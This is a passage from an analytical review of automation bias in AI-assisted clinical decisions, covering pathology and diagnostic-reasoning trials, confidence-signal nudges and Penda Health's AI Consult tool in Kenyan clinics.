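Some of that pull is reasonable. Averaging two independent estimates of about equal accuracy is a sensible strategy, and the experts' estimates did become more accurate with AI. The statistical model probably also overestimates the AI's influence. An expert who never looked at the AI's figure would still tend to agree with it when both were close to the truth, and some of that agreement would appear in the model as influence. A second round of estimates without AI would have shown how much to subtract from the estimated influence.

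The table shows how the countdown affected the experts' errors, in percentage points, along with their harmful reversals and the weight of the AI's estimate.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Harmful reversals | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in harmful reversals | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

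The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common. The time limit also made little difference in the pilot, whose participants were mostly nurses. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe rather than more frequent. The estimates in harmful reversals were further from the truth with the countdown, but there were only 19 such reversals in each condition and the estimates varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

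The experts also seemed to rely on the AI more when they were short of time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that a related measure of reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.65 in harmful reversals. Less consistent estimates could explain some of this increase. Hurried experts were less accurate without AI, and if their own estimates also varied more from one round to the next, their first estimate would predict their final one less well. The statistical model would then give more weight to the AI's figure even if the experts paid it no more attention.

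The countdown also differed from the time pressure of a busy laboratory. The image blurred after about seven and a half seconds, although participants could still answer after that. A pathologist with many specimens can hurry through the easy ones and spend longer on a difficult one.

### When the first judgement is wrong too

The pathology experiment did not compare the two orders. Its second round was more like an AI-first workflow, because the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and saw the AI's figure while they examined each image again. Küper's dermatologists, who had only just given their own ratings, moved much less towards the AI. This difference fits the idea that people hold more firmly to a judgement they have just made. However, the task may also explain it, because the dermatologists were judging something they see every day, while people are generally poor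 at estimating the share of cells in an image by eye.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer cannot protect a clinician who makes the same mistake as the AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues analysed wrong estimates from what appears to be the same experiment. When the AI's wrong figure was within 15 points of the expert's own, and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the expert's first figure. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's figure and 0.47 for the expert's. These values are rough, because the weights are hard to estimate separately when the two figures are so close. But they suggest that experts trust the AI more when it seems to confirm what they already thought.

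Errors could often occur when the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong judgement. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of physicians assessing the risk of repeated ear infections, in which two thirds of all errors occurred in such cases. Almost none of the physicians changed their minds in those cases. Requiring a first answer would not have helped, since the physicians already had one. It might even have made them more confident, because the AI's opinion would have seemed to confirm theirs independently.

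### The time it takes to judge first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds per case in the AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group. The 57-second difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six AI-second physicians who had not always followed the instructions. A clinician who uses the tool with 20 patients a day would spend 19 to 31 more minutes a day if the AI's answer came second.

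The physicians in the trial wrote out several diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A clinic could save time by asking doctors to enter only their leading diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which would take a few seconds. Reaching that diagnosis takes longer, but doctors would normally have to do that thinking without the AI anyway. Part of the time that an AI-first workflow saves may therefore be time that clinicians no longer spend forming their own view.

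The bigger problem is that software can require clinicians to enter an answer but can't make them think carefully about it. The six physicians who departed from the instructions were about one in seven of the AI-second group, and some of them pasted in only the case, without their own answers. They had volunteered for a paid study, and a member of the research team was available throughout the session. A doctor with a full waiting room has much more reason to type the first plausible diagnosis just to see the AI's answer. Such a careless guess gives the doctor little to compare with the AI's advice and could itself anchor the doctor's thinking. The pathologists' unaided estimates were also less accurate with a countdown, so even a sincere first judgement is less useful when rushed.

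For decisions where a wrong diagnosis would be especially dangerous, a hospital could require clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. It could then check a sample of these cases to see how often clinicians change their answers. If their first answer almost always matches the AI's, or they almost always abandon it, the first step may have become a formality. Alternatively, the hospital could use software that checks the notes clinicians already write, running in the background and commenting only afterwards, as some clinics in Kenya have done.

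## ChatGPT errors shown to physicians trained in AI

Training in AI is supposed to make clinicians better at judging an AI's answer, which asking them to judge the case first does not do. A physician who has learned that LLMs can be wrong in fluent prose, and has practised looking for their mistakes, should be harder to mislead. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Lahore tested whether physicians with such training would still follow wrong advice from ChatGPT, in a trial later published in NEJM AI.

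### Three flawed recommendations out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six clinical vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, for each vignette, could choose to open a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 of the physicians, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

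The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls for "subtle yet clinically significant errors" that trained doctors should be able to identify. In an invented example, a man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms. These are signs of a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. A flawed recommendation might discuss his age, smoking and pain correctly but leave out the blood pressures and conclude that he is having a heart attack. Doctors give blood thinners for a heart attack, and these could kill a patient with a torn aorta.

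Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and next steps. But in the scoring plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and each other item earned at most one. The overall score therefore depends heavily on whether the physician chose the right diagnosis.

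| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model, are slightly larger than the raw differences between the averages (11.6 and 14.4 points). The spread of the top-diagnosis scores implies that graders seldom gave half marks, so the average scores on that measure are close to the shares of correct diagnoses.

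These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had correct advice on three of the vignettes. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was twice as large, at 28 points on the reasoning score and almost 37 on the top diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Wrong advice can't have misled physicians who never opened it, so among those who did, the difference on the flawed vignettes may have been around 40 points on the reasoning score.

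That calculation could be somewhat off. A physician who caught one planted error may have become suspicious of the correct recommendations too, so part of the loss may have come from rejecting good advice. The trial also used only three texts with wrong advice. The confidence intervals account for the small number of physicians but not for the choice of errors, and a different three could have been much easier or harder to spot.

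### What the 14 points measure

The two groups diagnosed the same patients, so harder cases can't explain the difference between them, as they might have in Dratsch's mammography experiment. But as in that experiment, nobody worked without advice, so the difference on the three vignettes with flawed advice combines the harm from that advice with the benefit the other group got from correct advice.

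Suppose physicians given correct advice scored 85% on these vignettes and those given wrong advice scored 57%. If both groups would have scored 75% unaided, the wrong advice lowered scores by 18 points and the correct advice raised them by 10. If they would have scored 60% unaided, the wrong advice lowered scores by only 3 points and the correct advice raised them by 25. ChatGPT's errors are a serious danger in the first case, but in the second, an error mostly means that the physician goes without help on that patient.

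For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT, even when half of its recommendations contained an error. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, a separate trial in the same registry as one of the Lahore registrations, is designed to make that comparison between LLM-trained doctors who have access to GPT-4o and others who have only standard resources.

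### What it shows about training

All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez concludes that the training did not prevent the effect in these physicians, but that the trial neither estimates what the training does nor shows that it is ineffective. That is right, because judging the course requires knowing how much untrained physicians would have lost. The trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it did nothing, and if they would have lost 10, it made the loss worse.

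Everyone in the trial had the same AI training, so it cannot show whether training makes physicians more or less likely to accept AI errors. Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, of Campus Bio-Medico in Rome, discussed the trial in a letter to NEJM AI. Branda told the Italian news agency LaPresse that AI training does not protect physicians and sometimes exposes them more, because feeling competent lowers their vigilance. This could be true, because a physician who has passed a course on evaluating AI output may trust their own ability to notice an error and so look less carefully.

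A proper test would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each given either flawed or error-free advice. It would also have to measure the effect of training when the AI is right, since a course that taught physicians to distrust all AI advice would raise their resistance rate but lower their adoption rate. Little of this work exists. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the video about the pitfalls of medical AI made little difference, but a short video is a much weaker intervention than a 20-hour course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with a chatbot in a web application. It notes that evaluations of automation bias at this stage of training are still limited.

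The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Learning that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes gives a physician a reason to trust all its advice a little less, but no way to tell which advice to reject. For that, the physician needs to know where a particular tool tends to fail, or to have medical knowledge relevant to the case. In the invented example, the useful lesson is to check which of the patient's findings the recommendation left out, but even that would be little help to a physician who does not know what unequal blood pressures mean.

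Ciccozzi and Branda would rather change the organisation around the physician than add more training. They propose independent audits, stress tests before a hospital starts using a tool, and compulsory review of high-risk decisions. These proposals are reasonable whether or not training works.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have raised a more basic objection to the trial, which is that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A mislabelled blood sample or a mistaken referral letter would also lower physicians' scores, but that would not be automation bias. The Lahore trial compared right and wrong advice from ChatGPT, so it shows that physicians used the advice, but not that they gave it extra weight because of its source.

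In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but about half the physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained AI model, and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on a par with experts in the field. Each physician received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, and the wrong ones came with plausible supporting findings.

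The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and about 38 points higher among the other physicians. The label made no significant difference in either group.

| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
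|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Overall, the radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. These figures may understate how often the physicians were wrong, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as a correct answer even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one.

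Physicians' opinions of the source had little to do with whether they followed its advice. Radiologists rated the advice worse when they believed an AI had produced it, yet they were no better at rejecting it. Opinions about AI advice also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated advice labelled as AI more highly than the same advice labelled as human.

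Gaube's experiment gives the objection considerable support. Physicians seem to have been misled by the advice itself, and labeling it as AI seems to have added little or nothing. The evidence is not conclusive, because the margins of error allow for a difference of ten points or more between the two labels when the advice was wrong. The experiment also used short, static findings written by people, so it tested only the effect of the label. Branda and Khanna and colleagues argue that part of an LLM's influence may come from its fluency. To test that, researchers would have to compare an LLM's wrong recommendation with the same error as a human colleague would express it, including any hesitation.

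The distinction matters less to patients than to psychologists, because the man with the torn aorta is in the same danger whether his doctor believed ChatGPT or a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, and that the two can then discuss it. Software can show every physician a diagnosis for every patient before they have formed a view. Even if a wrong answer from an AI is no more persuasive than a colleague's, physicians may receive many more of them, and the same error may reach thousands of patients. If the objection is right, it mainly changes the choice of remedy. Teaching physicians to check any advice against the patient's findings would address the problem better than teaching them to be wary of machines.

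### Physicians with more than ten years' experience

According to LaPresse, Ciccozzi also noted that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the planted errors than their younger colleagues. He took this as a sign that clinical experience does not protect against the temptation to trust AI.

A trial of 44 people can barely support a claim that errors hurt senior physicians more than junior ones. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an early registration, planned for 50 physicians, enough to detect an overall difference of 8 points between the two trial groups. Comparing senior and junior physicians is harder because it requires measuring the loss from errors separately in each and then comparing the two losses. If half the physicians were senior, the losses would have to differ by about 16 points to be detected equally reliably,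 which is more than the whole effect of the errors. If only a quarter were senior, each trial group would contain five or six of them, and the losses would have to differ by more than 18 points. Unusually low scores from a couple of senior physicians could produce such a difference.

A larger loss among senior physicians could have causes other than experience itself. Senior physicians finished medical school longer ago, may have specialised in fields far from the vignettes, and may have had less practice with LLMs outside the course.

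Most other evidence conflicts with the Lahore result. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did best with wrong suggestions, Küper's more experienced dermatologists resisted wrong advice more often, and Columbia DBMI reports that resistance increased with clinical experience in the study by Xu and colleagues. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor anything else the researchers measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The Lahore result could still be real. Dratsch's radiologists and Küper's dermatologists were judging the kind of image they see at work, whereas a physician ten years into one specialty may be out of practice with vignettes from across medicine. A larger trial would need to confirm the result before hospitals had good reason to set different rules for senior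 physicians.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Physicians in the study by Gaube and colleagues were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore suggested that a tool that displayed its confidence level could help when physicians already have some doubt. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted the results of a second trial, which tested a version of this idea.

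In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians, again all trained in AI, diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six vignettes. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

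Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain appears to offset about half of the 14-point loss in the first trial. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and different physicians, and the confidence interval ranges from a tenth of that loss to nearly all of it.

The 7.6 points are an average over three vignettes with wrong advice and three with correct advice, and the display could have affected the two groups very differently. A red or orange light might lead physicians to reject correct advice, and a green light might lead them to accept correct advice they would otherwise have ignored. The table shows three invented combinations of effects that would all produce the same overall result, and what each would mean in a clinic where only 10% of recommendations are wrong.

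| Change with right advice | Change with wrong advice | Overall change in the trial | Overall change if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | +10.2 points | +7.6 points | +5.5 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

In the last row, the display protects physicians best from wrong advice but still lowers their average score in the clinic, because they see right advice nine times as often as wrong advice. The display might still be worth having if the errors it prevents are the more harmful ones. But a hospital cannot tell from the trial's overall result which row applies to it. Qazi and colleagues call the display a scalable strategy for preserving clinical judgement, but that claim is premature without separate results for right and wrong advice.

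### How the light gets its colour

According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the signal is based on confidence ratings for the recommendation from three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), which software averages. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is above that figure but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. Even a green signal comes with a standard warning about relying on AI.

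Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 60%, the average is about 82% and the light is red. If they rate it at 100%, 100% and 97%, the average is 99% and the light is orange. So physicians would see orange for many recommendations that are almost certainly right.

A red light is also easy to misread. It marks advice that is less reliable than ChatGPT's average, but people have learned that red means stop. In this example, a recommendation with an average rating of 88% would get a red light, although it would be right almost nine times out of ten if the ratings were accurate. A physician who rejected everything with a red light could reject more good advice than bad.

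Qazi and colleagues describe the display as a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people's attention. But it also gives physicians the combined opinion of three AI models on whether the recommendation is right. Some of the improvement may have come from following this second opinion, in which case the physicians were depending on better AI advice without having become better at judging it. The trial also can't show whether the accuracy figure or the light would have worked alone, because it tested them together.

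### When the models are confidently wrong

The planted errors were probably easier for the signal to detect than ChatGPT's own errors would be in a clinic. The researchers had inserted them into recommendations that ChatGPT had generated in advance, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. A model that gets a case wrong by itself may well repeat the error when asked to rate its answer.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured how well one LLM's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. The model scored 78% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, it scored 46%, so it was if anything slightly more confident when it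 was wrong. Asking it to rate its certainty from 1 to 5 worked no better on the hard questions. Asking each question five times and checking whether the answers agreed was no better either, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

That model was weak by current standards. It answered only 27% of the hard questions correctly, even when it always looked up sources first. Fewer questions would be hard for a stronger model, and rating a finished recommendation may be easier than producing one. Still, it is a concern that the safety signal worked on the easy questions but failed on the hard ones, where physicians would need it most.

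Using three models from different companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each model independently misses 20% of errors, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, that rate is 20%, and the second and third models add nothing. Models trained on much the same medical literature presumably fall somewhere in between.

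If a signal meant to warn physicians about wrong AI recommendations fails, it can leave them worse off than having no signal. Chanda and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may work like citations, in that their mere presence can increase reliance whether or not they are valid. A hypothetical example shows why the signal's quality matters. An AI gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Without a signal, physicians accept 90% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With a signal, they accept 75% of the right and 25% of the wrong recommendations that it flags. They accept 92% of the right and 65% of the wrong recommendations that it doesn't flag, because the lack of a warning reassures them. A useful signal flags 60 of the wrong recommendations and 135 of the right ones, while a useless signal flags a fifth of each.

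| | No signal | Useful signal | Useless signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 41 | 57 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 810 | 805 | 797 |

With the useful signal, physicians accept nine fewer wrong diagnoses and five fewer correct ones. It would prevent many more wrong acceptances if it did not also make physicians less careful with the 40 errors it misses. With the useless signal, physicians accept more wrong diagnoses and fewer correct ones than they would without it. A hospital's software could easily have a signal that is useful for common illnesses and useless for rare ones, and a good average result would hide the difference.

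*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes a stricter use of confidence, in which the software shows a recommendation only when the model's confidence is high enough. This would also spare clinicians from checking weak suggestions. In the example, hiding the recommendations that carried warnings would remove 60 of the 100 errors, and only 5% of the remaining advice would be wrong. The 40 high-confidence errors would still reach physicians, who would have even more reason to trust what they saw. Physicians would also lose 135 correct recommendations, perhaps on the difficult cases where they most wanted help.

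A colour or a number also gives a physician no reasoning to check. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring scheme for LLM answers, treats overconfidence as a measurable failure. It reserves its highest mark for answers that separate what is established from what is probable or possible, explain where the uncertainty comes from and, where relevant, propose a step that would reduce it. For the man with chest pain, such an answer might note that a heart attack would not usually explain the difference in blood pressure between his arms, and that a CT scan could rule out a torn aorta. The physician can act on that whether or not the model's confidence is well founded. This still depends on the model taking the blood pressures into account, and a model that is confidently wrong has usually failed to account for that kind of detail. In the Kenyan clinics,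 the traffic light instead rates the clinician's own decisions.

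## An AI safety check in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi that see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, diagnoses and prescribes independently, and rarely has a senior colleague to ask. Since February 2024, officers have been able to use AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks their notes for mistakes. Studies of the tool provide scarce evidence from real patients and errors that researchers did not plant. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 studies of AI decision support in ordinary primary care. All were in high-income countries, and two had evaluated safety.

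### From a typed note to a coloured signal

In the first version of AI Consult, officers had to click a button to get written advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The officer types the patient's complaint, history, test orders, diagnosis and prescription into separate fields of the electronic record. Each time the officer leaves a field, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. GPT-4o also receives a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of how to grade problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up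 about a possible danger to the patient, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing. The officer can then change the entry, which starts another check, or leave it as it is.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

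The workflow is mostly human-first, because officers enter their own diagnosis before the tool comments on it. But the tool comments on the patient's history before they do so, and its advice can influence the diagnosis.

Three studies have tested the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed records from the version with the button. Korom and colleagues compared the notes of clinicians with and without the automatic version. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients for 14 days in a later randomized trial.

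| | Safety review | Study of errors | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of visits | July to September 2024 | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Version | 1, opened with a button | 2, automatic | 2, automatic |
| Size | 1,469 records | 39,849 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,691 patients |
| Comparison | Notes before and after the advice | Notes of clinicians with and without the tool | Patients of officers with and without the tool |

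### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

For the safety review, a panel of 30 physicians practising in Kenya compared the officer's first notes, GPT-4o's reply and the final notes for each patient. In most cases, a single physician judged the record.

The physicians found a safety concern in the officers' own first notes in 547 records (37%), and the possible harm was severe or life-threatening in 137 of them. GPT-4o's replies agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 115 of them (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Replies ran to several paragraphs, so one that agreed with the guidelines overall could still include a bad suggestion. The most common problems were recommending an unsuitable medicine (54 replies) and leaving out an important possible diagnosis (37).

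Officers fully adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations, partly adopted 42, and did not act on the other 48. So 67 of the 115, or 58%, reached the final record.

That is close to a direct count of accepted wrong advice, because GPT-4o made the errors itself, the officers were treating real patients, and the first notes show what each officer had written before seeing the reply. The count is inexact because an officer might already have had a plan in mind but not yet typed it.

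The final record shows only what the officer planned, so the figure doesn't count injured patients either. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the cases with harmful advice and found no patient who had been harmed. However, even if the true risk of injury were as high as one in 20, the chance of seeing no injuries among 67 patients would be about 3%. Penda's records might also have missed patients who went to a different clinic.

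The number of recommendations judged harmful depends heavily on who reviews them. Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of replies were harmful by their standard, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000, so the two groups must have applied different standards. In the safety review, one physician contributed 10 of the 37 recommendations classed as major concerns. A later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement.

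### Were officers more willing to follow bad advice?

Agweyu and colleagues compare how often officers followed harmful recommendations (58%) with how often they used good advice. In 118 records, about 22% of the cases with a risk to remove, the advice reduced a risk that was present in the first notes. The safety review concludes that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance. The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118 records, but the detailed results show that it was fully removed in 67 and partly removed in 51.

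The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts inaction differently depending on whether the AI's advice was good or harmful. Officers made no change in response to the AI in 62% of all the records. Suppose an officer prescribes an antibiotic for a viral cold and changes nothing after GPT-4o responds. If GPT-4o flagged the antibiotic as wrong, the officer is counted as ignoring good advice. If GPT-4o approved it, harmful advice is counted as reaching the final record. In most of the 37 major cases, the later audit found an omission of this kind, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes, rather than a new harmful suggestion.

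When GPT-4o endorses an officer's mistake, it still matters, because a safety check is meant to catch mistakes. But this is an omission error, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o led the officer to abandon a correct decision.

Officers ignored good advice in more than five times as many records as they accepted bad advice. In 362 records, the officer continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from GPT-4o, while harmful advice reached the final record in 67 cases. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool's less suitable advice contributed to this. It sometimes recommended tests or medicines that the clinics did not have, and officers said that such replies made them trust it less.

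### Fewer errors in the notes

The second version gave the same kind of advice without officers having to ask for it. Penda gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, selecting them by a method equivalent to random assignment. For the other half, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded GPT-4o's alerts but did not display them.

To measure errors, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, the physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period of the study, from March 2025. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions in errors and the numbers of visits needed to avoid one error.

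| | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | About 57% | About 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that these very high error rates may have inflated the apparent benefit, and that the study measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way. When two physicians rated the same visit, they also often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error. Their agreement scored only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement cannot explain why one group did better, since the raters did not know who had the tool. But it makes the absolute numbers doubtful, including the estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda.

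A more serious problem is that the physicians rated only the notes. An officer might tell a mother to bring her child back if the fever lasts, without writing it down. If a red alert then prompts the officer to add a sentence about follow-up, the visit gets a better score even though the mother heard the same advice. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement could therefore be in the notes and not in the care.

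*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions, so the researchers did not have to rely only on the health workers' own notes to assess the plans. The feedback led health workers to change their prescriptions for more than half the patients, which shows that clinicians do not always ignore such advice.

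OpenAI funded the Kenyan study of errors, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, which had developed the tool. Concealing the groups from the raters protects against favouritism in individual scores, but not in decisions such as what to count as an error. The later trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

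In the study of errors, patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report clearly better results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### What a green tick meant

The same ratings show how well the colours matched the physicians' judgement. The table gives the error rate by the visit's last signal, whether or not the clinician could see it.

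| Last signal | Diagnosis rated as an error | Treatment rated as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green. But even after green, when GPT-4o had raised no concern, physicians judged that one diagnosis in five and one treatment in three had an error. An officer who takes the green tick as approval may stop looking for problems, much as a radiologist may relax when the software has marked nothing on a mammogram. Shadow mode would allow a comparison between officers who see a green tick on a first entry and officers for whom it stays hidden. If those who see the tick go on to make more errors, the reassurance is doing harm.

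Staff at Penda filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which concerned deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software was running out of the clinician's view and had raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

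In three further cases, AI Consult failed to catch a mistake, including one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but harm is reported only if someone notices it and connects it to the visit.

### A randomized trial with two answers

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The trial counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition.

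Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can show opposite effects if officers with the tool worked more often in clinics with higher treatment failure rates. In this invented example, the tool helps in both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined.

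| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their trial, but something like this is the most likely cause. They randomized officers rather than patients, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 with and 585 without. A few officers with many patients and unusual failure rates could have a similar effect.

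The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because it comes closer to comparing patients at the same clinic. But it does not establish a benefit, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weak evidence of a benefit, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

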